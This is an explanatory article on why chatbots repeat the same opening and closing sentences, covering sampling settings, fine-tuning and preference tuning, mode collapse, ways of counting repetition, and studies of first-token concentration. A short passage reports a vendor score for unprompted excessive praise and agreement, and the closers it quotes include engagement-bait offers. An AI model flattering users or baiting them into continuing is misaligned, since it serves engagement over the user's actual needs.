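# Identical openings and closings in chatbot answers: how they arise and what they show about training

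## What the repeated sentences are and where they can come from

Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude often begin and end their answers with nearly the same sentences, whatever the question. An answer about tax law and an answer about sourdough may both open with "Great question" and close with "If you want, I can also...". Such framing sentences open or close an answer and carry little of its content. Those at the start are called openers, and those at the end are called closers. Developers publish little about how they train their models, so these sentences are tempting evidence about training because anyone can see them in the output. The strength of that evidence depends on where a sentence came from, and there are several possible sources.

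Closers drew complaints in March 2026. TechRadar's *ChatGPT vous bombarde de questions après chaque réponse ?* describes asking ChatGPT about heart valve replacement. ChatGPT gave a complete answer, then offered to explain what the operation feels like, how risky it is, what the survival rates are and which celebrities have had one. Similar offers followed almost every answer from the models OpenAI had just released. elDiarioAR's *¿ChatGPT te hace clickbait?* collected closers that other users had posted, in which ChatGPT offered to reveal three even better cars, a 30-second trick for ribs or a common mistake that ruins acoustic ceilings. These closers all offer more information, but the wording changes with the topic, so a search for identical strings would miss some of them. Neither article counted anything, and people tend to post the answers that annoy them.

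For openers there is something firmer. Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, gave the same prompts to five chat models of 2024 and looked for the phrases that set each one apart. GPT-4o's answers tended to begin with "certainly" or "below is", Claude 3.5 Sonnet's with "according to the text" or "based on the text". (The Claude phrases only make sense when the prompt supplies a text, so the prompts had a hand in them.)

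A fixed phrase is not a fault in itself. Letters conventionally open with "Dear" and close with "Yours sincerely", and Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) note in *Verbal Tics in Frontier Language Models* that a conventional phrase can orient a reader. They reserve the term "verbal tic" for an expression that recurs with little connection to what the exchange needs, and they class repeated openings, summaries and invitations to continue as "stock framing". By that test, an offer of more detail may be welcome after a difficult medical answer but unnecessary after an answer naming the capital of Peru.

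### Three findings that go by one name

"Chatbots repeat themselves" can mean three things. Across-prompt repetition is the same wording in answers to different questions, as in the examples above. Same-prompt repetition is similarity among answers to one question asked many times. Models from different companies may also produce the same wording as each other.

Much of the best-known evidence concerns repetition among answers to the same prompt. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) gave each model 100 open-ended requests, 50 times each. They compared the answers using embeddings, lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning, and found high average similarity in most cases. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) replied that answers to one prompt resemble each other anyway because they share a topic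 and a format, and that the original study had no human answers for comparison. They still found some excess similarity with a stricter test.

Neither paper set out to study framing sentences, but Jiang and colleagues paired answers at random from their whole pool and found a similarity of only 0.1 to 0.2, where 1 means identical. This is no evidence of repetition across prompts, but it hardly rules it out, because the score covers entire answers. Two long answers on different subjects could share their first five words and still score low.

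Jiang and colleagues found that DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o, which come from different companies, both wrote "Elevate your iPhone with our" when asked to describe a line of phone cases. *Can AI writing be salvaged?* (2024) found the same odd phrases, such as "hung in the air", in fiction and other prose from all three models it examined. It suggested that the developers' training data overlap or that one model learned from another's output, which is a reasonable guess. Both findings concern phrases in the body of a text, whereas openers differed noticeably among the models in Sun and colleagues' study. A classifier that saw only the first token of each answer identified the right model about half the time, compared with one time in five for random guessing among the five models.

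### How a model produces an answer

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it takes in everything so far (the question $x$ and the tokens already written) and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The probability of a whole answer $y$ is the product of these steps:

$$p(y \mid x) = \prod_{t} p(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})$$

Software then picks one token, usually by a weighted random draw called sampling, and appends it to the text. The model uses the extended text to compute probabilities for the next token. Once an answer begins with "Great", "question" becomes very likely.

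A setting called temperature, $T$, controls how often the software draws less likely tokens. It raises each probability to the power $1/T$ and rescales the results so that they add up to 1. Suppose that after some question the first token is "Great" with probability 0.6, "The" with 0.3 and "Sure" with 0.1. At $T = 1$ these probabilities don't change. At $T = 0.5$ they become about 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02, and at $T = 2$ about 0.47, 0.33 and 0.19. Another common setting, top-p, excludes the least likely tokens. With top-p at 0.9 and $T = 1$, the software draws only from the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to at least 90%, which excludes "Sure".

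These settings can strengthen or weaken a habit, but the numbers they work on come from the model. Sun and colleagues generated answers from one model, Llama 3.1 8B, with four sampling methods and trained a classifier to tell the methods apart. The classifier was right 59.6% of the time on the easiest pair of methods, compared with 50% for random guessing. So the sampling method had little detectable effect on the text, at least in that model, and is unlikely to be the source of a stock opener.

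The settings cannot explain why "Great" has a high probability after each of a thousand unrelated questions. To explain that, we have to look at the stages in which a developer makes a chatbot.

### From base model to product

A developer first trains a network to predict the next token in a very large body of text. The resulting base model continues the text it is given, so after a question it may write an answer, or five more questions, as on an exam sheet. The web includes forum replies that begin "Great question" and, by now, a good deal of chatbot output, so a base model already gives such sentences some probability. Post-training is all the later training that turns the base model into an assistant.

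The developer next trains the model to imitate example answers, a step called **supervised fine-tuning (SFT)**. If many of the examples open with "Certainly!", the model becomes more likely to open that way after all sorts of questions. The examples may come from people or from another model. Training on another model's answers, called distillation, can pass on that model's habits. Sun and colleagues tuned two different base models on the same ChatGPT dialogues, which made the two much harder to tell apart.

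Preference tuning trains a chatbot on judgments about which of two answers is better. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the developer fits a reward model to many such judgments, uses it to score answers, and adjusts the chatbot toward answers that score highly. Direct preference optimization (DPO) skips the reward model and trains on the pairs themselves, raising the probability of the better answer relative to the worse one. In both methods, raters normally judge each answer as a whole. An opener that happens to appear in the preferred answers can therefore become more likely, whether or not any rater cared about it.

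In reinforcement learning on mathematics, code and some instructions, a program can test whether the answer is right. The reward then depends on the result of that test, so including "Great question" doesn't raise it. Training can still reinforce the phrase if the answers that pass happen to contain it.

In a chat application, the model usually reads a system prompt before the user's message. This is a set of instructions from the developer or operator, and a line such as "end by offering a next step" could produce repeated closings even if the model wasn't trained to write them. Users can also add their own instructions. The application may also have an output filter, software outside the model that can block an answer or replace it with a fixed message. That message would be exactly the same every time because it isn't sampled from the model.

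Users can't easily tell which of these layers produces a repeated sentence. TechRadar's *Finalmente conseguí que ChatGPT dejara de preguntar "¿Quieres que...?"*, from August 2025, recounts one user's attempts to stop ChatGPT from closing with "Do you want me to...?" Switching off a setting for follow-up suggestions did nothing, and neither did an instruction to ask no follow-up questions, but "You must never end an answer with a question" worked. In the March 2026 trial, a longer instruction made the offers rarer without ending them. Instructions can evidently reduce these closers, but a partial failure would look the same whether the closers came from training or from a conflicting system prompt.

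The layers can also change without notice. Wu and colleagues record that Xiaomi replaced the model behind one of its services on 25 September 2026 and kept the name. Developers sometimes announce a change of wording. The Indian Express' *OpenAI updates ChatGPT to cut ‘cringe’ replies and improve answer quality* reports that OpenAI promised fewer phrases like "Stop. Take a breath."

Many training stages could be responsible, so it would help to measure a model after each one. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) did this in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* using Olmo 3, a family of models whose developer releases the intermediate versions. They drew 16 answers to each prompt at temperature 0.6 and measured how far the answers differed in meaning, so their results cover only repetition among answers to the same prompt.

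One line of models, Think, learned by imitating the written-out reasoning of two other models. It lost 62% of the base model's diversity at SFT and another 4% at DPO, then regained 4% in reinforcement learning on checkable tasks. A second line, Instruct, started from Think's SFT model and imitated answers from a wider mix of sources. It had lost 38% by the end of SFT, a figure that includes some recovery from Think's earlier loss, and it lost another 23% at DPO and 5% in reinforcement learning. Models that went straight from the base model to reinforcement learning kept 93%. The type of stage alone is therefore a rather poor guide to how much it narrows the answers, because the data and the order of the stages matter too.

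### Mode collapse

This narrowing is usually called mode collapse, meaning that a model concentrates its probability on a few of the many answers it could give. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists earlier studies that report it under RLHF and other preference tuning, even where several answers would have been valid. Mode collapse is easy to overlook because it shows only when many answers are compared. As *Evaluation Blindness* (2026) points out, each collapsed answer can be good on whatever the developer measures, so a check that grades answers one at a time will pass them all.

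Mode collapse does not by itself explain why chatbots open every answer alike. Researchers usually measure it by how much the answers to a single question vary, not by how similar the answers to different questions are. If a model always used the same opener for a given question, but a different opener for each of 1,000 questions, its openers would have collapsed completely without any repetition across questions.

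Information theory puts the difference in one line. Let $X$ be the question and $S$ the opener, and let the entropy $H$ measure how spread out a set of probabilities is, with zero meaning that one outcome is certain. Then

$$H(S) = H(S \mid X) + I(S; X)$$

The first term on the right measures how much openers vary for a given question. The second, the mutual information, measures how much the opener depends on the question. If a model settles on one opener per question, the first term is small, but the second can be small or large. The same opener appears everywhere only if both terms are small.

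Conversely, a model could begin every answer with "Great question" and then write fifty quite different poems, and a similarity score over whole answers would be low. A stock opener is fixed wording attached to changing content. Karouzos and colleagues saw something close to the reverse in Olmo 3, where the vocabulary stayed varied, or grew more so, while the meaning narrowed. Explaining a stock opener therefore requires, besides collapse, a reason why the model favours the same sentence after unrelated questions.

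### "I don't know"

Researchers knew of one such reason before anyone tuned a chatbot on preferences. In the mid-2010s they trained fairly small networks to predict the next line in film subtitles and other conversations. In *A Diversity-Promoting Objective Function for Neural Conversation Models*, Li, Galley and colleagues (2015) found that these systems gave safe, commonplace replies regardless of the input. "I don't know" was the top-ranked reply to three unrelated questions, although only 0.45% of the training sentences contained it.

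*Neural Approaches to Conversational AI* (2018) gives part of the explanation, which is that "I don't know" is a plausible reply to almost any question. *Teaching Machines to Converse* (2020) adds that dull replies resemble each other, while interesting ones differ. Suppose informative replies to some question have a combined probability of 95%, spread evenly over 100 sentences, and "I don't know" has the remaining 5%. Each informative sentence then has a probability of less than 1%, so "I don't know" is the most probable single reply.

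The software chose "I don't know" every time because it used beam search, which looks for the most probable whole reply. A chatbot that samples would give that reply in about one in twenty answers in the same example, so the old mechanism doesn't carry over unchanged. If a present-day opener appears in most answers under ordinary sampling, its probability must be high, and something in training or in the prompt must have made it so.

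To remedy this, Li and colleagues subtracted a penalty, $\lambda \log p(T)$, from the score $\log p(T \mid S)$, which had been used alone to rank replies. Here $S$ is now the line to be answered, $T$ is the reply, and $\lambda$ sets the penalty's weight. The penalty counts against replies that are probable whatever the line was, so in effect it directly penalises repetition across prompts. *Generating Informative and Diverse Conversational Responses via Adversarial Information Maximization* (2018) notes that a system can alternate between "I haven't a clue" and "I haven't the foggiest" and remain just as uninformative, so varying the wording would not have been enough.

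Niu and Bansal (2020) argued in *AVGOUT* that even a rare word becomes dull if a model puts it in too many replies, so a list of common phrases is a poor way to identify dull language. They averaged the model's own output probabilities instead, because a model can produce a dull reply more often than its training text does.

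## How repetition is counted, and against what baseline

Niu and Bansal's point about dull words also applies to openers. "Great question" becomes a habit because it appears in so many answers, and counting can show this. It is harder to decide which answers to count and how often an ordinary writer would use the phrase.

### Counting a phrase

Wu and colleagues define the response incidence of a phrase $p$ as the share of answers that contain it at least once:

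$$I_p = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\{p \text{ occurs in answer } i\}$$

Here $N$ is the number of answers, and the term after the summation sign is 1 if the phrase occurs in answer $i$ and 0 if it doesn't. If 120 of 1,000 answers open with "Great question", the incidence is 12%.

Another 1,000 answers would give a slightly different figure. The standard error is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.12 \times 0.88}{1000}} \approx 0.0103$$

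and a 95% interval extends about 1.96 standard errors either way. So the estimate is 12%, plus or minus 2 points. With only 50 answers, six of them sharing the opener, the estimate would still be 12% but the margin would be 9 points.

This calculation treats the answers as independent, which they may not be. Suppose the 1,000 answers came from 100 questions asked ten times each. If one answer to a question opens with "Great question", the other nine are probably more likely to open that way too, so they add less information than nine answers to new questions would. With a correlation of 0.5 between answers to the same question, the variance grows by a factor of $1 + 9 \times 0.5 = 5.5$, and the margin rises from 2 points to nearly 5. Asking 1,000 different questions once each is a better way to measure across-prompt repetition.

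Wu and colleagues calculate incidence separately for each model, language and subject area. A combined figure can hide differences between these groups. For example, the 120 answers in the example above might all come from the 200 replies to how-to questions. The opener would then appear in 60% of those replies and in none of the others, and "12%" would describe neither group.

The measured rate of repetition also depends on what the researcher counts as a match. "Great question!" and "That's a great question" could count as one phrase or two. Closings are harder to match, because an offer to explain survival rates and an offer to list cheaper cars may share only the words "If you want, I can". A search for those words, limited to the last sentence of each answer, would find both.

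Another common measure, occurrences per thousand words, is misleading for framing sentences because it depends on answer length. One "Great question" is a rate of 20 per thousand words in a 50-word answer, but only 1 per thousand in a 1,000-word answer. If two models opened every answer with it, the one with longer answers would appear to have a much weaker habit.

Some models also show their reasoning before they answer. Wu and colleagues mention a Chinese forum thread whose participants tracked recurring openers in the visible reasoning of DeepSeek-R1, a model from early 2025, over what they said were many trials. Their count is weak evidence of how the model's final answers begin.

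A high incidence doesn't make a phrase a fault, so Wu and colleagues propose a second measure. Let $A_{i,p}$ be 1 if an annotator judges that the phrase is unnecessary or inappropriate at least once in answer $i$, and 0 otherwise. The contextually unwarranted incidence is then

$$U_p = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\{p \text{ occurs in answer } i\}\,A_{i,p}$$

If annotators object to the opener in 90 of the 120 answers, $U_p$ is 9%. $U_p$ cannot exceed $I_p$, and $U_p/I_p$ (75% here) is the share of answers with the phrase in which it was out of place. A program can calculate $I_p$ in seconds, but calculating $U_p$ requires human judgments, and annotators will sometimes disagree about whether an offer of more help was welcome. Wu and colleagues therefore ask researchers to publish the level of agreement between annotators, and to train annotators on appropriate uses of the phrase as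 well as on errors.

### Counting without a list

Incidence only covers phrases that somebody thought to look for. To find others, a researcher can group the answers by their first five words and calculate the prefix share, which is the share of answers in the largest group. The result depends heavily on the number of words used. "Great question! Sourdough needs a" and "Great question! Capital gains are" share their first two words but fall into different five-word groups. If 300 of 1,000 answers begin "Great question" and then go straight to the subject, the two-word share is at least 30%, while the five-word share could be close to zero. The share cannot rise as the prefix gets longer, so it makes sense to calculate it at several lengths.

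The most common prefix in a sample ranks first partly by chance, because it is selected from hundreds of candidates. Wu and colleagues recommend finding patterns in one sample and measuring them in another, which removes this selection bias.

The prefix share measures only the largest group. Suppose two models each use their most common opener in 12% of answers. The first model begins every other answer differently, while the second has eight openers at 12% each and a ninth at 4%. Ecologists and linguists distinguish these cases with an effective number, the exponential of the Shannon entropy. It is the number of equally common openers that would give the same entropy. For 1,000 answers, it is about 563 for the first model and just under 9 for the second.

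A different measure is the share of first sentences that are unique. In *The Chameleon's Limit*, Xiao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) applied it to models playing invented people. They wrote 1,144 profiles with 26 attributes each, such as age, country and occupation, and had eight models introduce themselves as each person three times. They calculated the share for the first 500 usable texts from each model, ignoring capitalization. They also replaced names and numbers in each first sentence with placeholders, so that "I'm Maria, 34" and "I'm Ahmed, 61" became the same, and recorded the share of texts with the most common resulting pattern.

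| Model | Unique first sentences | Commonest skeleton |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 57.4% | 13.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 71.8% | 2.9% |
| CoSER-Llama-8B | 73.5% | 20.5% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 75.1% | 4.3% |
| Qwen3-32B | 77.2% | 7.5% |
| HER-32B | 93.2% | 1.3% |
| CoSER-Qwen-32B | 93.8% | 1.4% |
| MiniMax-M2-Her | 96.3% | 2.1% |

The two columns disagree about CoSER-Llama-8B, a model tuned for role-play. It has more unique first sentences than Qwen3-4B, yet a fifth of its texts share one skeleton. Most of its openings could count as unique even though many were the same sentence with a different name. The skeleton is the more useful measure for framing sentences, because a user still recognises a sentence when only the name has changed.

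These figures are the closest thing here to a direct count of repeated openers, but they come from a single task. Anyone introducing themselves is likely to begin with a greeting and a name, and Xiao and colleagues had no human self-introductions for comparison. The models wrote three texts for each profile, so some of the matches may be between texts about the same invented person. None of the eight models is a GPT, Claude or Gemini model, and the instruction to stay in character may well have suppressed the usual assistant phrases.

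### One question or many

Whatever the measure, the researcher has to choose which answers to compare. Let $s(y, y')$ be any score of the similarity between two answers, from 0 for nothing in common to 1 for identical. Per-input diversity compares answers to the same question, and across-input diversity compares answers to different questions:

$$D_{\text{per}} = 1 - \mathbb{E}\left[s(y,y') \mid x = x'\right] \qquad D_{\text{across}} = 1 - \mathbb{E}\left[s(y,y') \mid x \neq x'\right]$$

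Here $x$ and $x'$ are the questions that $y$ and $y'$ answer, and $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over pairs. Low per-input diversity is same-prompt repetition, and low across-input diversity is across-prompt repetition.

Schaeffer and colleagues cite Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2024), *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, as finding that RLHF reduces output diversity relative to SFT. This result alone doesn't show whether openers have converged across prompts, because less variety among answers to the same prompt would be enough to produce it.

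The self-introductions show that a model can have one kind of diversity without much of the other. Xiao and colleagues measured seven features of the text, such as length, hedging and the use of "I", and calculated how much of the variation came from differences between the invented people and how much from differences among the three texts a model wrote for each person. Differences between people accounted for about half the variation for Qwen3-4B, but only 17% for MiniMax-M2-Her, whose openings were the most varied of all. Two introductions that MiniMax-M2-Her wrote for the same person differed almost as much as two it wrote for different people.

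Averages over pairs also make a repeated phrase look rarer than it is. If an opener appears in 12% of answers, whatever the question, the chance that two answers both have it is $0.12^2$, or 1.4%. An opener in 60% of answers would be shared by only 36% of pairs. The incidence is closer to the user's experience, because a user reads answers one at a time.

### Telling models apart by their wording

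Sun and colleagues measured how well a classifier can identify the model that wrote an answer. They collected 11,000 answers from each of five chat models, trained the classifier on 10,000 from each and tested it on the rest. It identified the right model 97.1% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. A much simpler classifier that used only the single words and pairs of words in each answer reached 85.5%.

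The simpler classifier shows which phrases distinguished each model. Besides the two models' stock openers, they included "such as" and "overall" for GPT-4o and "here" for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Among four smaller open models, Gemma 2 stood out for "let me" and "know if", presumably from a closer such as "Let me know if you have questions". This is one of the few signs of a closer in any of these studies, although the method wasn't designed to detect closers.

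These differences hold up across prompts. A classifier that Sun and colleagues trained on the four open models' answers to one collection of prompts identified the model correctly 88% to 99% of the time on three other collections. When they asked the same models to keep to 100 words, accuracy fell only from 96.3% to 93.0%. For the chat models, accuracy fell to 88.9% when they shuffled the words of each answer. Shuffling breaks up any opening sentence, so much of what identifies a model must lie in its general vocabulary.

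A high score in this test therefore does not measure how often a model repeats itself. Suppose one model opens 12% of its answers with "Great question" and another never does. A classifier that relied on this phrase alone would recognise 12% of the first model's answers, assign everything else to the second model and be right 56% of the time, hardly better than chance. If both models used the phrase in 90% of their answers, it would not help the classifier. The test detects only habits that differ between models, and some of the complaints about chatbots concern habits they share.

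Sun and colleagues also compared the first words of base models' outputs with those of tuned models. The base models shared many first words, such as "the", "and" and "of", while the tuned models differed from one another. This is consistent with post-training giving each model its own openers, but it does not test that explanation, because the two groups had different tasks. The base models were given web passages to continue and the tuned models were given requests to answer, and there is no particular reason for a continuation to start with "Certainly".

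### Whole answers and the 0.8 threshold

Sun and colleagues found models easy to tell apart, but Jiang and colleagues found their answers strikingly alike. Both can be true, because two models may express the same idea in different words. Jiang and colleagues took their 100 requests from about 26,000 open-ended requests that users had sent to GPT-4. In the main part of their study, they tested 25 models at a temperature of 1.0 and a top-p of 0.9. For each model and request, they averaged the embedding similarity over all pairs of the 50 answers. The average exceeded 0.8 in 79% of cases. With a sampling method meant to increase variety, 61.2% of pairs still scored above 0.8.

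Answers from different models were almost as close, with averages between 0.71 and 0.82. DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o scored 0.81, and their descriptions of the phone cases also shared the phrases "sleek, without compromising" and "with bold, eye-catching". Two versions of Qwen produced the same motto for a page about wealth and self-help: "Empower Your Journey: Unlock Success, Build Wealth, Transform Yourself". Both versions come from one developer, so their match is weaker evidence of convergence across the industry than the phone case descriptions.

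All of this is repetition among answers to the same prompt, within a model or between models. Researchers dispute how much of it would occur anyway. Jiang and colleagues compared it with randomly drawn pairs of answers, which had almost always been written for different requests. Schaeffer and colleagues repeated that comparison and found that the random pairs had a median similarity of about 0.11, with 0.8 at the 99.95th percentile. They regard this as far too easy a test. An answer about a new religion and an answer about oxygen in the atmosphere share no topic, so any writer who kept to the subject would look repetitive by comparison.

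They proposed a stricter comparison, between answers to the same request that express different ideas. One metaphor for time might compare it to a river and another to a thief. To find such pairs in Jiang and colleagues' own data, they used two methods:

- A language model read 100 answers to each of 15 requests and labelled the main idea of each. Pairs with different labels had a median similarity of 0.70, and 20% of them scored above 0.8.
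- A program grouped the answers to 50 requests by their embeddings. Pairs from different groups had a median of 0.72, and 32% of them scored above 0.8.

Two answers can score above 0.8 without expressing the same idea. Still, 61.2% of Jiang and colleagues' pairs passed that threshold, two to three times the share among pairs with different ideas, so some effect remains. This ratio is rough because the two shares come from different sets of models and different sampling. The stricter baseline also consists of answers by models, so any style the models share would raise it and hide some of the effect.

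Only human answers to the same requests would show how much repetition is normal, and neither team has them. Schaeffer and colleagues ran a small trial with paid participants on three requests, but left out the results because they suspected that chatbots had written most of the submissions. The lack of human answers matters even for the most quoted example, the comparison of time to a river. People have made that comparison since ancient times, and a large group of them might well make it as often as the models do.

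That example has changed since the study first appeared. Schaeffer and colleagues quote an earlier version, in which metaphors for time from 25 models "form just two primary clusters", one about rivers and one about weavers. In the current version, Jiang and colleagues describe "two visually prominent regions in the 2D projection" and state that the random pairs are not a matched baseline. They also accept sampling methods and other remedies outside training as part of the solution, alongside changes to training. They did not test prompting, which Schaeffer and colleagues found can increase the measured variety.

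To check the two clusters, Schaeffer and colleagues collected 750 metaphors for time from 15 newer models and had a language model label what each one compared time to. A river appeared in 80.5% of the answers and a weaver in 13.6%, and some answers offered several metaphors. In 2,150 of the answers Jiang and colleagues had collected, the figures were 90.2% and 3.3%. This is response incidence again, applied to an idea instead of a phrase, and it gives a clearer picture than the similarity scores did. The models use one metaphor far more than any other, and the rest form a long tail with no second cluster of comparable size.

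### A baseline for openers and closers

Schaeffer and colleagues compared answers to unrelated requests, both within a model and between models. This small check matters more for framing sentences than the main dispute does, because two answers from a model with stock phrases should resemble each other slightly more than answers from two different models. The similarity scores were 0.111 within a model and 0.109 between models. Either these models had hardly any habits of their own, or the score cannot detect them. Sun and colleagues' classifier results make the second explanation more likely, although they come from a different set of models.

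Whole-answer similarity is therefore the wrong measure for openers and closers. The most suitable measure is how often a pattern appears in the first or last sentence across many different questions, with one answer to each. Prefix shares and skeletons can help find candidate patterns, and annotators can then judge how often the sentence was unwarranted.

The objection to unrelated questions is also much weaker for openings and closings. Jiang and colleagues found unrelated questions too easy a baseline because a shared topic makes answers alike. But a shared topic can't explain why the same sentence opens answers about tax law and sourdough, so unrelated questions are the right place to look for this kind of repetition. A shared genre could still explain some of it, since people on a help desk also open and close with stock sentences. Wu and colleagues point out that an encyclopedia article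 and a support conversation follow different norms, so human answers are a fair comparison only if they serve the same purpose. Human replies written before ChatGPT's release in November 2022 would at least avoid the problem that spoiled Schaeffer and colleagues' trial.

No large count of this kind is available for the chatbots people use now. Wu and colleagues, who searched for studies up to 1 October 2026, describe comparable measurements of the newest releases as sparse, and the studies they summarise mostly concern vocabulary, grammar and agreement with the user. They did find a different kind of measure for a current model. Anthropic scores its models for unprompted excessive praise, agreement or apology on a scale from 1 to 10, where lower is better. Claude Opus 5.5, released in September 2026, averaged 1.60 over about 4,000 automated tests, compared with 1.77 for Opus 5. This average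 cannot be converted into a share of answers that begin with praise, because it could come from mild flattery in many conversations or heavy flattery in a few.

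## Why repetition gathers at the start and end of an answer

Answers about capital gains and sourdough need different sentences in the middle, but both could open with "Great question" and close with an offer of more help. Such sentences say little about the topic, so they fit almost any answer and can recur across prompts. Whether they do depends on how the model distributes probability at the start and end of an answer. Researchers have measured this fairly well for the start but hardly at all for the end.

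### The first token

When the software samples the first token, the model's input includes the question but none of the answer. A good answer about sourdough could begin with "Sourdough", "Flour", "To" or "Great". Openings that name the subject split their probability among many wordings, which change with every question. "Great question" suits nearly all questions, so each training example that contains it makes it more likely in answers to all kinds of questions. "I don't know" had a similar advantage in the dialogue systems of the 2010s, but it replaced the answer, while an opener can precede a full answer.

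By the fiftieth token, the text contains fifty tokens about flour and water, and these rule out most of the continuations that would fit an answer about tax.

So far this is only an argument from how models write. Kim and No (2026), in *Diversifying RLVR Rollouts via First-Token Exploration*, measured the first choice directly in models solving mathematics problems. They skipped blank space and control markers and took the first token with any meaning, which was typically a word like "First", "Let" or "To". They then made each model begin with each of its 20 most probable first tokens in turn, let it finish as usual and checked the result. These are some of their figures for GSM8K, a collection of school word problems:

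| Tuned model | Mean probability of top first token | Correct when starting with top token | Correct when starting with 20th token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 57.0% | 75.3% | 70.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 65.3% | 87.7% | 85.4% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 73.9% | 70.8% | 68.0% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 77.3% | 92.5% | 90.3% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 97.4% | 96.4% | 90.1% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 99.5% | 96.7% | 96.6% |

For Qwen2.5-7B, the 20th most likely first token was about 50,000 times less probable than the most likely one, yet starting with it lowered accuracy by only two points. The models' strong preference for one opening therefore has little to do with getting the answer right. In the base version of Gemma 4 31B, by contrast, the probabilities were less concentrated, and accuracy fell from 70% with the top token to 55% with the 20th. In the tuned version, the preference is much stronger, but the choice of first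 token has almost no effect on accuracy. Comparing the two versions cannot show which stage of post-training caused the difference.

Kim and No tracked the probability of the top first token during reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, and found that it rose steadily. They point out that the training method scores an answer as a whole and gives every token in it the same credit, so the most common opener gets credit for the correct reasoning that follows. When they drew the first tokens evenly from the 20 most probable candidates during training, the top token's probability in Qwen2.5-7B stayed roughly level. Accuracy on GSM8K reached 91.9%, compared with 91.1% for the ordinary method, so the stronger preference for one opener was evidently not needed for better reasoning.

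These results cover mathematics and some code, and they measure concentration for one question at a time. A mean of 99.5% could in principle arise even if each problem had a different most likely first token. That seems unlikely with openers as general as "To" and "Let", but word problems are a single genre, and the figures don't cover questions about tax or bread. Answers that share a first token may also have different opening sentences, since "Let" could begin "Let x be the number of eggs" or "Let's break this down".

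Yang, Li and Holtzman (2025), in *LLM Probability Concentration*, looked at a wider range of tasks, including news, stories and exam questions. They used the average entropy per token to calculate a branching factor, the effective number of next tokens. Tuned models typically had branching factors two to five times lower than their base models, and at the first few positions the factor could drop from 12 to 1.2.

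The branching factor usually kept falling as an answer went on, in both base and tuned models, so the models became more predictable later in the answer. Repetition can still gather at the start, because the later predictability depends on the text already written, which varies with the prompt. After "Leave the dough in a warm", the word "place" is very likely, but an answer about tax would not contain that sentence. Near-certainty leads to the same words across prompts only when the cue is also the same, as it nearly is at the start.

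*Semantic-guided Diverse Decoding for Large Language Model* (2025) found that, in one set of outputs, token probabilities rose with position, but the first tokens were also unusually probable. The paper attributes the high probability of the first tokens to common opening phrases such as "To solve this problem".

### The markers before the answer

Chat software wraps each message in a template, with markers that show where the user's turn starts and ends and where the assistant's turn starts. In every conversation, the same marker comes between the question and the first token of the answer. If a developer uses this template in SFT, the marker also precedes every example answer. When many of those answers start with "Certainly", the marker could become a cue for that word, whatever the question.

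Yun, An and colleagues (2025) tested how much such templates matter in *The Price of Format*. They gave five tuned models the same requests, both in the usual chat template and as a bare instruction. For some of the models, they also tested two formats in between, one with the template's layout but meaningless markers and one with only the plain words "user" and "assistant". They sampled many answers to each request and measured how much the answers differed in meaning or topic.

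The bare instruction produced more variety than the full template in 41 of 45 combinations of model and task. When Llama 3 8B completed short stories from one dataset, the average distance between answers was 0.19 with the template and 0.38 without it. The plain words "user" and "assistant" were enough to reduce variety, so the dialogue form seems to matter more than any particular marker. Raising the temperature increased variety less with the template than without it. Yun and colleagues also found that entropy over the first 50 tokens was lower with the template.

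In another experiment, they fine-tuned a small Llama model twice on the same examples, once with the template and once without. They then prompted each version in the format used to train it. The version without the template gave more varied answers on eight of nine tasks. The examples alone cannot explain that difference, because they were the same for both versions.

All of this evidence concerns repeated answers to the same prompt, and Yun and colleagues did not count openers. Some of the extra variety without the template may also be worthless, because a tuned model may then treat the request as the beginning of a document and drift off topic. When a reward model picked the best of several answers, those written with the template won more often. Qwen2.5's template also includes a line saying that the model is a helpful assistant, so the comparison for that model mixes the effect of the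 markers with the effect of a system prompt. The lower entropy at the start is what we would expect if the markers triggered stock openers, but this remains an inference.

### Which words tuning changes

An older study, *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs* (Lin, Ravichander and colleagues, 2023), shows which individual words post-training makes more likely. The researchers had a chat model answer 1,000 requests, always taking the most probable token. At every position, they gave the base model the question and the answer so far, and noted where the chat model's token ranked among the base model's choices.

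The base and chat versions of Llama 2 7B had the same top token at 77.7% of positions. At 92.2% of positions, the chat model's token was among the base model's top three. The share of lower-ranked tokens, about 8%, was similarly small in the two other pairs of models tested. Many of these tokens were stylistic, such as "Thank", "Hello", "Of" before "course" and "Great" before "question". Some came at the ends of answers. "Rem", the first piece of "Remember", began a closing reminder, and other tokens encouraged the user to ask more.

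The small percentage is a little misleading, because the base model received the chat model's words as context. Once the answer begins with "Great", a base model will also rank "question" highly, so the comparison counts a change at the first word but not at the second. Tuning may therefore need to change only one token to produce an eight-token sentence. Lin and colleagues noticed something similar with content. When given the beginning "Thank you for asking! The", the base model could write the rest of a fluent answer by itself.

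Yang and colleagues tested this idea by having a base model with 70 billion parameters write most of each answer. Whenever it was unsure of the next token, a smaller tuned model supplied one word. Most of these interventions came early, and the branching factor dropped quickly after them. Yang and colleagues take this as support for the view that post-training mainly steers a model toward beginnings it could already continue. This view fits openers well. However, both studies used models from 2023 and 2024, and the proportions may differ in newer ones.

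Lin and colleagues also found that the gap between base and chat model was widest at the start and narrowed as the answer went on. Closers could still owe a lot to tuning, because the study counted positions from the beginning and answers vary in length. One answer's closer may fall at position 80 and another's at position 400. The average at each position therefore mixes a few closers with a lot of ordinary content, which could easily hide a large change in last sentences. Counting positions backward from the end would avoid this.

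### Top-p and the eight-token opener

High probabilities at each step do not guarantee that a whole sentence will recur. Suppose an opener has eight tokens, and each has probability 0.97 once the earlier ones are in place. If the software samples from the full distribution, the chance of the complete opener is

$$0.97^8 \approx 0.78$$

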